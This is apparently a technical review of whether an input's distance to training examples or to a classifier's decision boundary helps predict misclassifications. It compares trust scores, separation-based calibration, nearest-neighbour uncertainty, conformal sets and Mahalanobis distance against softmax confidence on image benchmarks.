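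A ResNet-34 trained on 66 million of these images was 98.75% accurate. An estimated 53% of the misclassified images lay within a very small distance of the true boundary, compared with 6% of images in general. If 6% of all test images are that close, the network misclassifies about 11% of those images and about 0.6% of the rest. These results strongly support the rate claim, that images near the boundary are misclassified more often, but only narrowly support the share claim, that most misclassified images are near the boundary.

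The network's own boundary was close to nearly all the images. When Kindermans and Staats changed pixels by a barely visible amount, accuracy fell to 12.9%, and the images whose predicted class changed were no closer to the true boundary than images in general. When they changed only the numbers that determine the curve, so that every altered image was still a proper drawing, accuracy never fell below 94.8%. Most of the small changes that reach the network's boundary therefore lead to images that the drawing process would never produce.

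The margin in pixel space is an imperfect guide to errors, in part because it reflects both how close an input is to a real ambiguity and how easily unnatural changes can mislead the network. Kindermans and Staats found that adding random noise to the training images made the network harder to mislead with unnatural changes. The attacks that still worked mostly succeeded on images near the true boundary.

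### A different answer need not be the right one

The radius is the distance to any other class, including another wrong one. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a deer as a horse, with scores of 10 for horse, 9.8 for dog and 2 for deer. A tiny change to the pixels may turn the answer into "dog", which is still wrong. The small radius is a good reason to doubt the prediction, but it doesn't show that the image lies between horse and deer, or that the network was close to the right answer. With only two classes, a wrong answer can only change to the right one.

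Radius-aware training deals with this during training, when the true label is known. It minimizes the loss for the true class, so for a misclassified image, only closeness to the correct region reduces the loss. But when the network is in use, the method again measures the distance to any other class.

Which class is nearest also depends on how the network was trained. For each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* found the 50 directions in which the boundary was closest and recorded the class on the other side. With ordinary training, a few classes dominated. Adversarial training spread the directions more evenly over the other classes for every kind of image except birds and ships. The paper concludes that adversarial training makes the classes near an image reflect less of what the image resembles. It didn't include misclassified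 images, so it doesn't show how often the right class is the nearest one when the network is wrong.

### Errors in two-dimensional pictures

Researchers often support the intuition with a picture in which errors gather where two clouds of points meet. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from astronomy. To find exploding stars and other changes in the sky, software subtracts an older image from a new one. Most of the signals that remain are false, from causes such as slightly misaligned images. The paper's network labels each signal as real or bogus.

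The network represents each candidate as 64 numbers in its last hidden layer. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues mapped these in two dimensions with UMAP, a program that links each point to its nearest neighbours in feature space and then looks for a flat layout that keeps neighbours together. The real and bogus candidates formed two broad regions, and most of the misclassified and ambiguous candidates lay near the border between them.

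Because UMAP is designed to preserve neighbourhoods, the map is some evidence that the errors have neighbours from both classes in feature space. The map can also help identify kinds of error. One region holds candidates so faint that they are hard to tell from background noise, which suggests that the classes really overlap there.

The map can't show how far an error is from the decision boundary. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues warn against reading much into its large-scale distances and use it only alongside their measurements. According to *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, such projections change distances and can put points that are far apart on the same spot, and a position on the map doesn't correspond to a particular input. The layout also depends on the settings, which Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues chose from 20 combinations by how widely each spread the points.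 The map also doesn't give an error rate, which would require counting the correct predictions near the border as well.

Some of the plotted errors may be correct classifications. The training labels mark every detection from the real survey as bogus, although some are real events that the network is supposed to find. A candidate labeled bogus that the network classifies as real could be one of these events.

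With two classes, ranking the candidates by distance from the boundary in feature space gives the same order as ranking them by confidence. Counting the errors at each confidence level would therefore be a simpler way to see how concentrated they are near the boundary, and it would need no projection.

Another option is to draw a cross-section, a flat slice through input space that contains a real image. Distances within the slice are exact. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* uses such slices to show how the boundary runs around CIFAR-10 images. But each slice covers only two of the image's 3,072 dimensions, so the boundary may be much closer in a direction outside the slice.

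## Can distances to training examples be turned into a probability of being right?

A separation of 0.67 means that an input lies nearer to its predicted class than to the others. That prediction could have a 70% or a 99% chance of being right, depending on the dataset and the model. Chouraqui and colleagues therefore use labeled examples that the model did not see in training to learn the conversion from separation to probability.

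### Fitting a curve to separation

1. Split the data at random into a training set (60%), a held-out set (20%) and a test set (20%), and train the model on the first.
2. For each held-out input, compute its separation from the training examples and note whether the model's prediction is right.
3. Group held-out inputs with similar separation and calculate the model's accuracy in each group.
4. Fit a curve through these accuracies that never falls as separation rises. This is called isotonic regression.
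5. For a new input, compute the separation and read the confidence off the curve.

Suppose there are five groups of 100 held-out inputs each.

| Separation | Accuracy in the group | Confidence after fitting |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0 | 70% | 67% |
| 1 | 64% | 67% |
| 2 | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 99% | 99% |

The accuracy drops between the second and third groups, so isotonic regression assigns both groups their average accuracy. A new input with a separation of 2 gets a confidence of 95%. The same input can get a different confidence with another model that predicts the same class, because that model makes different errors on the held-out set.

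Chouraqui and colleagues also tried a smooth S-shaped curve. It nearly matched the isotonic curve at positive separations but fitted the few inputs with negative separations poorly.

### Calibration on five image collections

They tested the method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, 50,000 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and 30,000 images of hands signing 24 letters. The models were a random forest, gradient boosting (a series of decision trees, each correcting the ones before it) and a convolutional neural network. They repeated every experiment on 100 random splits of the data and compared the method with up to eight standard ways of calibrating the model's own score. One of these was isotonic regression, so the same kind of curve could be fitted to both the distances and the model's score.

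The table gives the average ECE in percent, where lower is better.

| Images | Boosting, fast-separation | Boosting, own score, isotonic | Boosting, own score, best method | Network, fast-separation | Network, own score, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.34 | 1.74 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Traffic signs | 0.61 | 10.04 | 1.42 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Hand signs | 0.07 | 4.01 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
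| Fashion-MNIST | 0.79 | 3.82 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.41 | 7.70 | 1.51 | 1.12 | 1.28 |

Full separation gave almost the same results as fast-separation. With the random forest, fast-separation had a lower ECE than every other method on all five datasets, though on MNIST the next-best method's was only 0.02 points higher.

In the 2022 version, Chouraqui and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes from the geometric signal, because both sides of the comparison use isotonic regression. The results for gradient boosting on traffic signs only partly support this. Histogram binning, another standard method, reduced the ECE of the model's own score from 10.04% to 1.42% without using distances. Most of the gap between 10.04% and 0.61% is therefore due to how isotonic regression was applied to the model's score. One possible reason is that their software library fits a separate curve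 for each class and then rescales the results to add up to one, while separation gets a single curve. With 43 classes, that rescaling could add a lot of error.

For the neural network, the two signals are nearly tied. Isotonic regression was the best of the eight methods on all five datasets, and fast-separation beat it by more than 0.02 points only on CIFAR-10. The 2022 version did not include this comparison for the network, and separation had the lowest ECE on every dataset in that version.

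### Why a low ECE doesn't show that a score finds errors

Chouraqui and colleagues point out that if a model gives every input the same confidence, the best calibration can do is set that confidence to the model's average accuracy. The ECE is then almost zero even though the confidence is useless for finding errors, as with the four predictions that all got a confidence of 0.5.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried this on a vision transformer that classified 85% of ImageNet photographs correctly. They used 10,000 images for calibration and 40,000 for testing.

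| Confidence | ECE |
|---|---|
| The network's own | 9.42% |
| After isotonic regression | 4.53% |
| After temperature scaling (dividing all class scores by one constant before the softmax) | 2.59% |
| The same for every image | 0.18% |

They recommend also reporting a measure such as negative log-likelihood, which penalizes a model for giving the true class a low probability. The constant score raised negative log-likelihood from 0.65 to 1.45.

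Chouraqui and colleagues did not include a constant score in their comparison, but we can estimate its ECE, which would be the chance difference between the model's accuracy on the held-out set and on the test set. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, each of these sets has at least 12,000 images, so the difference would average about 0.5 percentage points at most, whatever the model's accuracy. Fast-separation's ECE was at least 0.75% on Fashion-MNIST and 1.12% on CIFAR-10. A constant score would therefore have had a lower ECE than separation on both datasets, even though it contains no information about individual images.

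Fitting the curve can't make separation better at finding errors either. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two inputs, so the calibrated confidence ranks them as separation did, except for new ties like the one at 67% in the example. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) argues more generally that a classifier that withholds its least trusted predictions gains nothing from calibration that preserves their order.

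Calibrating a network during training can even make its errors harder to find. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, trained a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 with focal loss, which gives less weight to images the network already classifies confidently. ECE fell from 14.98% to 5.66%, but the AUROC for detecting errors also fell slightly, from 0.849 to 0.846. Label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than certain, also improves calibration, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered the AUROC from 0.901 to 0.814. Zhu and colleagues explain that such methods lower the confidence of correct predictions too, making them harder to distinguish from errors.

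In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) found the same conflict after adding a distance to the score. He or she trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and used 1,000 further images to fit a formula that estimates the chance of error from the softmax confidence and the entropy, a measure of how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes. A second formula also used the distance from the image's features to the centre of its predicted class.

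| | Confidence and entropy | With distance added |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 2.61% | 1.92% |
| AUROC | 0.924 | 0.881 |
| Errors among the 5,000 most trusted of 10,000 predictions | 8 | 34 |

The distance made the score slightly better calibrated but much worse at ranking. Gogulapati tested only one trained network and warns against giving much weight to the difference in expected calibration error (ECE), because it is based on few errors. The distance also ignores the other classes, so it is a cruder measure than separation.

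### The accuracy curve near zero

The accuracy curve is better evidence than ECE that separation is related to errors. Chouraqui and colleagues plotted it for the random forest on MNIST, with the held-out digits divided into 50 groups. Accuracy was high at positive separations and changed around zero, where inputs go from dangerous to safe. They report similar behavior for the other models and datasets. This supports the claim that a model errs more often on dangerous inputs. But few of the digits were dangerous, and the plot doesn't show how many of the model's errors they account for.

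We can expect a change at zero because the model and a nearest-neighbour classifier disagree on every dangerous input, so they can't both be right. If the nearest-neighbour classifier is right on 60% of these inputs, the model is right on at most 40%.

How sharply accuracy changes therefore depends on how often the nearest neighbours have the correct class. Chouraqui and colleagues measured distances between raw images, and photographs of different things can have similar pixels because of their backgrounds. Suppose a network classifies 75% of photographs correctly, and a nearest-neighbour classifier working on the pixels gets 35%. On at least 40% of the photographs, the network is then right and the nearest neighbour is wrong, so these photographs all count as dangerous. On such data, a negative separation is weak evidence of an error. Chouraqui and colleagues suggest that future work measure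 distances between features from a middle layer of the network.

They also tried the method on two tables of data, one describing 1,599 red wines in six quality classes and the other 129,880 airline passengers who were either satisfied or not. Separation improved the confidence estimates in most experiments, by between 1% and 77%, but isotonic regression on the model's own score did better in a few. They designed the method for images and had no prior reason to expect distances to work on tables.

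The method also needs the training set whenever the model is in use. To save memory and time, Chouraqui and colleagues shrank the images, kept a random sample of them, or replaced them with the centres of clusters of similar images. This raised the speed to several hundred inputs per second. ECE changed little, except on the hand signs, where it rose. They attribute the rise to the small size of that dataset.

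### Estimating class probabilities from neighbours

Another approach estimates the probability of each class from the labels of nearby training examples, without using a curve. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues, 2022) does this in the feature space of a trained network. The method, NUQ, gives each of the input's nearest training examples a weight that shrinks with distance. The estimated probability of a class is its share of the total weight.

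For example, an input might be at distance 1 from an example of class A and distance 2 from an example of class B. With a bell-shaped weight of width 1, the weights are e^(−1²/2) = 0.61 and e^(−2²/2) = 0.14. The probability of A is 0.61/(0.61 + 0.14), or about 82%, so the estimated chance of error is 18%. With a width of 2, the probability of A would be only 59%. Kotelevskii and colleagues choose the width that gives the highest classification accuracy in cross-validation.

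If the two examples were 10 and 10.15 away instead, the probability would still be about 82%, though the input would be far from all the data. NUQ therefore adds a second term for how uncertain the probability estimate is:

uncertainty = (1 − largest class probability) + 1.6 · τ,

where τ is the estimate's approximate standard error. It grows as training examples become sparser, and doubles if their density falls to a quarter. The factor of 1.6 is the 2 from the limit of 2δ on the extra error, multiplied by 0.8, because the average size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 times its standard deviation. If τ is 0.05, the uncertainty in our example rises from 0.18 to 0.26.

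The estimate is useful for the network only if the neighbours mostly agree with its predictions. On CIFAR-100 they agreed on 97.5% of inputs, and most disagreements were on inputs with high uncertainty.

NUQ's uncertainty estimate is not fitted to held-out errors, unlike separation's confidence. Because the estimate includes an upper bound, it probably overstates the risk of error where training examples are sparse. It could also understate the risk, since the network has learned to group these same training examples by label, which may make the neighbourhood of a new input look less mixed than it is. Kotelevskii and colleagues' main tests measure how well NUQ detects unfamiliar inputs and decides when to refuse an answer, so they don't establish whether 26% uncertainty means a 26% chance of error.

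*Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* (2026) builds a classifier from the same weighted average and derives bounds on how far its class probabilities can be from the true ones. The bounds hold whether the classes overlap or are well separated, and computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the training set.

### Combining distance with the model's confidence

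Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, estimate the probability that a prediction is right from both the model's confidence and the input's average distance to its ten nearest neighbours in feature space, whatever their class. This distance measures whether the input lies in a sparse region, which is different from lying between classes.

They give an example of miscalibration that is missed when inputs are grouped by confidence alone. Half of the inputs lie in a dense region, where the model is right 90% of the time, and half in a sparse region, where it is right 50% of the time. If the model gives every input a confidence of 0.7, its ECE is zero because its overall accuracy is also 70%, but its confidence is 0.2 too low in the dense region and 0.2 too high in the sparse one.

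Xiong and colleagues looked for this pattern in 504 networks trained on ImageNet. They compared images with similar confidence from the densest and sparsest fifths of the data. Accuracy differed significantly between the two groups in more than 80% of the networks, or 72% after correcting for the number of tests, and temperature scaling did not noticeably reduce the problem. Distance can therefore help correct a confidence score even when it isn't a good substitute for one.

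Distance and confidence are on different scales, so *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) converts both to percentiles before combining them. For distance, it measures how far an input is from the hundredth-nearest training example of its predicted class, then calculates the share of correctly classified validation inputs that are farther from their own hundredth-nearest example. A value of 5% means that few correct predictions are that far away.

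But that doesn't mean the prediction has a 5% chance of being right. Suppose a model makes 9,500 correct predictions and 500 errors. If 475 of the correct predictions and 100 of the errors are at least this far out, a prediction in this group has an 83% chance of being right. To turn a percentile into a probability, we also need to know how the errors are distributed.

### What a conformal guarantee adds

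*Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) explains that conformal prediction guarantees that its set of possible classes contains the true one with at least a chosen probability, typically 95%. It doesn't estimate the chance that a single answer is right.

The nearest-neighbour version inverts the trust score and omits its filter, so a low ratio means the label fits well. According to *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026), Shafer and Vovk introduced this version in 2007, and it works in both input space and feature space.

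Suppose we want sets that contain the true label 90% of the time, and we have 99 labeled examples not used for training. We compute the ratio for each example's true label and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. A new input's set then includes every label whose ratio is no higher than the threshold. If the new input comes from the same distribution, the ratio for its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the true label.

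With a threshold of 1.3, an input with a ratio of 0.5 for A and 2 for B gets the set {A}, and an input equally far from both classes gets {A, B}, since both ratios are 1. With a threshold of 0.8, the second input would get an empty set. The guarantee holds even if distances predict the class poorly, but the threshold is then higher and the sets are larger.

*DANCE* (2026) uses the labels of the nearest neighbours instead of a ratio. Its prediction set contains every label found among them, and calibration determines how many neighbours to include to reach the chosen probability.

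The guarantee holds only on average over all inputs. If 10% of inputs lie between classes, the sets could contain the true class for 96% of the clear inputs and only 36% of the in-between ones, and still reach 90% overall. A set with only one label isn't guaranteed a 90% chance of being right either, because the guarantee averages over sets of all sizes.

A different guarantee limits the error rate among the predictions a classifier accepts. Gogulapati used labeled images to choose acceptance thresholds that would keep this rate at or below 5%, with 95% confidence. With 1,000 such images, the score based on confidence and entropy accepted 84.8% of test images, and adding distance to the score lowered this to 80.6%. Only about 2% of the accepted predictions were wrong with either score, because the method corrects for trying many thresholds. With 250 images, the first score still accepted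 70.8%, but the second could not meet the target at any threshold. This guarantee also covers only the average error rate for inputs from the same source, so it doesn't apply to individual images or after a distribution shift.

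## Do distances find errors that the model's own confidence misses?

A classifier already gives a confidence with each prediction, whereas distances to training examples take extra time and memory to compute. The distances are worth computing only if they find errors that the confidence misses.

### Small tables

The trust score is an input's distance to the nearest other class divided by its distance to the predicted class. Jiang and colleagues tested it on five small data sets from the UCI repository, using a neural network, a random forest and logistic regression on each. They split the data at random into halves, measured distances to the examples in one half, scored the model's predictions on the other, and averaged the results over repeated splits.

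They then ranked the predictions by each score and checked both ends of the list. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 test inputs wrong. A perfect score would put those 100 at the bottom, so we can judge a score by the share of errors among the lowest 100. At both ends, the trust score did consistently better than the model's own confidence for all three kinds of model. With many of the competing scores, moving up the list did not reliably raise the share of correct predictions.

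The comparison slightly favors the trust score because Jiang and colleagues tuned the strength of its outlier filter to detect errors on the training data, while the model's confidence had no setting to tune.

The trust score also outperformed the ratio of the distances to the nearest and second-nearest classes, which ignores the model's answer. Much of the trust score's advantage therefore seems to come from checking the model's answer against the neighbours.

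The trust score helps less when the model's own confidence is already good. As Jiang and colleagues trained a neural network on handwritten digits for longer, the network became more accurate and the trust score's lead over confidence shrank. The closed-top example shows why. The training 4s score 0 to 3, the training 9s score 8 to 10, and every drawing below 5.5 is really a 4.

| Drawing | Boundary at 3.5: answer | Margin | Trust score | Boundary at 5.5: answer | Margin | Trust score |
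|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 4 (right) | 0.1 | 11.5 | 4 (right) | 2.1 | 11.5 |
| 5.4 | 9 (wrong) | 1.9 | 0.92 | 4 (right) | 0.1 | 1.08 |

With the boundary at 3.5, a confidence that rises with the margin is higher for the wrong answer than for the right one, while the trust score is higher for the right one. After training moves the boundary to 5.5, both scores rank the drawings the same way, so the trust score adds nothing.

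### Image networks

Jiang and colleagues also tried the trust score on convolutional networks for four image collections: MNIST (99.1% accuracy), photographs of house numbers (95.5%), CIFAR-10 (93.6%) and CIFAR-100 (70.5%). They measured distances between the networks' class scores, between the outputs of the preceding layer, and between those outputs compressed to 20 numbers. The trust score was little or no better than the network's confidence, and the choice of layer made little difference. They call the result on CIFAR-100 essentially negative.

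The networks' accuracy can't explain the CIFAR-100 result, because that network misclassified almost 30% of the images and left plenty of errors to find.

A more likely explanation is that the distances come from the network's own feature space. In that space, training puts nearly all the training images on the correct side of the boundary. A new image that lands on the 9 side will usually have training 9s as its neighbours, so their labels will usually match the network's answer even when that answer is wrong. On CIFAR-100, Kotelevskii and colleagues found that predictions from neighbours in feature space matched a network's predictions on 97.5% of inputs. If the same was true here, disagreements between the neighbours and the network could have exposed fewer than one error in ten.

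When the neighbours and the network agree, the trust score can still rank the predictions, but it mostly measures how close the features are to another class, which the network's confidence already reflects. Confidence depends on the gaps between class scores, and each gap is the distance in feature space to the boundary between the two classes, multiplied by a number fixed for that pair.

Jiang and colleagues point to the number of dimensions, and distances do become harder to tell apart as dimensions increase. Suppose an input is 1 from the nearest example of the predicted class and 2 from the nearest example of any other class, so the squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 50 features that are unrelated to the class and vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 would add about 100, give or take 20, to the squared distance between any two inputs. If both squared distances grew by exactly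 100, the trust score would fall from 2 to about 1.01. In practice, the random differences of about 20 would hide the original difference of 3 between the squared distances.

This problem should be worst for raw pixels. It can't be the whole explanation in the networks' feature spaces, because Jiang and colleagues got similar results after compressing the features to 20 numbers.

### The large comparisons

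Researchers have proposed many other scores for detecting errors, usually comparing them with only a few others. Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from several separate lines of research on six image collections, including wildlife photographs and tissue samples. Their tests also covered distribution shift, such as blurred images or kinds of object missing from the training set. They left out the trust score but included the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from an image's features to the nearest class centre, adjusted for how much the features vary in each direction.

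The next table compares it with softmax confidence for vision transformers. It gives AURC in thousandths, so lower is better.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100 network, with CIFAR-10 images mixed in | 238 | 219 |
| House numbers, with digits left out of training | 147 | 124 |

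Softmax confidence detected errors better on ordinary and corrupted images, while the distance did better in many of the tests with unfamiliar classes. A network can't correctly classify an image whose class was not in the training set, so the images it gets wrong in these tests need not lie between known classes. Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no published method beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of errors.

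They also found that softmax confidence can perform worse than other scores purely because of rounding. Computers usually store probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which can't represent any value between about 0.99999994 and 1. If the top class's logit is 18 higher than its only rival's, its probability is 0.999999985, which the computer rounds to 1. A lead of 30 also rounds to 1, so both predictions get the same confidence.

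Rounding affected 82% of the vision transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10. It lowered the AUROC of softmax confidence from 0.949 to 0.859 and raised its AURC, where lower is better, from 0.95 to 3.48. The Mahalanobis distance, with an AURC of 1.48, then appears more than twice as good as softmax confidence, although it is worse at higher precision. Using 64-bit numbers or dividing the class scores by a constant before the softmax fixes the problem, and neither requires training examples.

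Even without rounding, images with confidences close to 1 can differ greatly. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, describe two CIFAR-100 images. A network classified the first correctly with a confidence of 1.0. It misclassified the second with a confidence of 0.998, ranking the true class 27th. Energy, a measure based on the size of the class scores, was 32.5 for the first image and 14.1 for the second. Softmax discards the overall size of the scores, since adding 10 to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

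But the two confidences are already in the right order, so the example doesn't show that softmax ranks errors badly. The extra information helped with a different task, choosing how many labels to include in a conformal prediction set. For one method on CIFAR-100, using energy reduced the average set size from 7.5 labels to 5.9 when the sets had to contain the true class 95% of the time, but didn't change it at 90%. Energy is also computed from the network's output, without using distances to training examples.

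In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) compared nine scores, including the trust score, on six medical image datasets, among them chest X-rays, breast ultrasounds and photographs of the retina. No score consistently beat softmax confidence, and the result was the same with two other network designs. They judged the scores by AUROC and trained the networks the same way where possible, so that a score would not look better just because its classifier was more accurate.

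The trust score did well on most of these collections but much worse than confidence on two, the kidney cells and the chest X-rays. Bernhardt and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of the feature spaces and found that the classes were less clearly separated on those two. Such maps distort distances, but poor separation is a plausible explanation because the ratio depends partly on chance where classes overlap. The trust score may therefore be least useful where class overlap causes errors.

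### Vision transformers and the redundancy of class distances

In October 2026, *A Canary in the Neural Mine* compared 20 scores on ImageNet-trained networks, including two kinds of vision transformer. The tests covered 77 kinds of distribution shift, 75 of them artificial corruptions such as noise and blur at various strengths. The table gives average AUROC for one vision transformer and two convolutional networks.

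| Score | ViT-B/16 (transformer) | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Trust score | 0.8262 | 0.8357 | 0.8073 |
| Distance to the boundary in feature space (Liu and Qin's ratio) | 0.8150 | 0.8300 | 0.8106 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| Distance to the nearest training examples of any class | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |
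| Confidence combined with a residual distance | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

The trust score was about 0.02 to 0.03 below softmax confidence on all three networks. The Mahalanobis distance was worse than guessing on the vision transformer, where it tended to rate wrong predictions as more reliable than correct ones. Its results varied widely between networks, so it is hard to rely on without labeled test data.

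The trust score compares better with softmax confidence by excess AURC (AURC minus the lowest value possible at the same accuracy) than by AUROC. Over five networks and 385 tests, it matched or beat softmax confidence in 130 tests by excess AURC but in only 17 by AUROC. AURC puts the most weight on errors among the most trusted predictions, which suggests that the trust score's weakness is mainly in how it ranks less trusted predictions.

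The paper attributes the failure of distances to their redundancy with softmax confidence. One experiment compared distances to training examples of the predicted class with distances to all training examples. Using only the predicted class raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when distance was the only score, but by only about 0.2 points when distance was combined with softmax confidence. The confidence already contained the class information that made distances to the predicted class better.

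But a single confidence value can't capture everything about an input's position. The vision transformer describes an image with 768 numbers. At any point in this feature space, a very small move in any of 767 independent directions leaves the confidence almost unchanged. An image can therefore be far from all the training examples and still get the same confidence as a typical one.

The residual distance in the last row of the table uses this leftover information. It ignores the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, since these mostly separate the classes. In the remaining directions, it measures how far the image is from its hundredth-nearest training example in the predicted class. A large residual distance means that the image is unusual for its predicted class, so the geometric information that the model's confidence misses is not about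 whether the image lies between classes.

Liu and Qin's ratio beat confidence on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, with an AUROC of 0.801 against 0.792 for a ResNet-18 and 0.800 against 0.787 for a wider network. But on the ImageNet networks its AUROC was up to 0.066 lower than that of confidence, so its advantage depends on the network and the data. None of these comparisons covers text, and distances between a language model's internal representations could behave differently.

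### Combining distance with confidence

In Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 experiment, combining the model's confidence with an image's distance from the centre of its predicted class ranked errors less well than confidence alone. Misclassified images lay farther from that centre on average (0.714, against 0.558 for correctly classified images), but distance alone had an AUROC of only 0.822, lower than that of confidence.

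Adding the distance to the score did harm mostly among the most trusted predictions. When the classifier kept half of its predictions, about four times as many errors got through with the distance as without it. When it kept 90%, the error counts were almost equal, at 286 and 282.

Gogulapati suggests that the way the scores were combined is partly to blame. The network's confidence averaged 0.981, so most predictions differ very little in confidence. The combining formula was fitted to estimate the chance of error, not to put predictions in the right order. For example, suppose two predictions have confidences of 0.999 and 0.99, and in each case a single other class gets the remaining probability. With the published weights, the formula ranks the first prediction as less trustworthy if its image's features are just 0.09 farther from their class centre than the second's. That is little more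 than half the average difference in distance between correct and wrong predictions.

This explanation is untested. Gogulapati tested ShiftGuard only on ordinary images, so the results don't show whether distance helps under distribution shift.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* avoids the problem of scale by combining percentiles instead of raw values:

combined score = w · ln(confidence percentile) + (1 − w) · ln(distance percentile).

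The method sets the weight w to maximize AUROC on ordinary validation images. The resulting w was 0.95 for networks whose confidence already ranks errors well and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, the weakest.

Suppose a prediction has a confidence percentile of 50%, but its distance percentile is 5% instead of a typical 50%. With w = 0.95, the low distance percentile reduces the combined score as much as a drop in the confidence percentile from 50% to 44% would. With w = 0.70, it reduces the score as much as a drop from 50% to 19% would. A high w therefore limits how much an uninformative distance can distort the combined score.

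The combined score matched or beat softmax confidence on excess AURC in 382 of the 385 tests, and its largest loss in AUROC was 0.0002. The gains were also small, with average AUROC rising by only 0.0008 on the vision transformer in the table. The two studies used different distances, networks and formulas, so we can't tell how much of the difference in their results comes from how they combined the scores.

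### Small changes to the input

Another way to find out whether an input is near the decision boundary is to change it slightly and see whether the answer changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, altered each image in six mild ways, including a two-degree rotation, a slight blur and faint noise. Their consistency score is high if the network gives the same answer with nearly the same confidence.

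On ordinary images, the score was worse at finding errors than softmax confidence, which it was meant to improve on. For convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet, with only the last layer retrained for the new task, the score's AUROC averaged 0.819, against 0.876 for softmax confidence. For vision transformers, the figures were 0.855 and 0.891. The extra runs made the score 8 to 15 times slower to compute on the convolutional networks.

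Kalita and Singh explain this with an inequality. Suppose a network's scores are 10 for cat and 8 for dog. To change the answer, an alteration must raise the dog score by at least 2 relative to the cat score. The smallest movement of the scores that does so raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 1, a distance of √2. In general, the answer can change only if

score gap ≤ √2 · (distance the scores move).

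The unaltered image already gives the gap, so the test can add information only if the scores of misclassified images move farther than those of correctly classified images with the same gap. To check this, Kalita and Singh sorted the images into ten groups by gap. Within the groups, the distance the scores moved separated errors from correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing.

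The consistency score does worse than Yan and Weng's radius, which beat confidence on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. The radius estimates the distance to the nearest boundary, while the consistency score uses only six fixed changes. Kalita and Singh beat softmax confidence on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with an AUROC of 0.939 against 0.920, by averaging the network's probabilities over flipped and shifted copies of each image. This averaging improves the confidence estimate but doesn't measure a distance.

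### When geometry adds information

Distances help most when the model's confidence ranks errors poorly. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* tests this with two versions of the same vision transformer that differ only in fine-tuning, the last stage of training. On ordinary ImageNet images, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.878 for the first version and 0.865 for the second. Under distribution shift, adding the residual distance raised AUROC by 0.08 percentage points for the first and 0.42 for the second. On ObjectNet, a separately collected set of photographs, the gains were about 0 and 1.04 points. The trend held across nine networks, so how well confidence ranks errors on ordinary labeled images roughly predicts the benefit of adding distances.

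Distances may also help if they come from a source that doesn't share the model's mistakes. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) takes distances from a separate network and accepts a classifier's prediction only if enough known images lie within a set distance of the new one. Like the residual distance, this measures whether an image is familiar, not whether it lies between classes.

Noise can raise a network's confidence in wrong answers. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, Kalita and Singh's consistency score beat the gap between the top two class scores by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Of the six image changes the score uses, blurring was the most useful, probably because it removes some of the noise and so tends to change answers that depended on it.

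But using this in practice requires labeled examples of the right kind of shift. When Kalita and Singh fitted a combined score to labeled images with the same type of noise as the test images, adding consistency raised AUROC by 0.13. The gain was 0.067 with other types of noise, 0.009 with clean images only, and 0.002 with unrelated corruptions such as blur. For blurred images, a score fitted to the other kinds of corruption did worse with consistency than without it.

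The largest gains were on deliberate attacks, which change an image so that the network becomes confident in a wrong class. Kalita and Singh measured how well each score separates clean images from attacked ones when the attack changes each pixel by at most 2, 4 or 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

| Score | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
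| Consistency score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Distance the features move under the six changes | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

The strongest attacks gave nearly every attacked image a higher softmax confidence than a typical clean image, so ranking images by confidence put them in almost exactly the wrong order. Mahalanobis distance detected attacked images better as the attacks grew stronger, presumably because larger changes pushed the features farther from every class.

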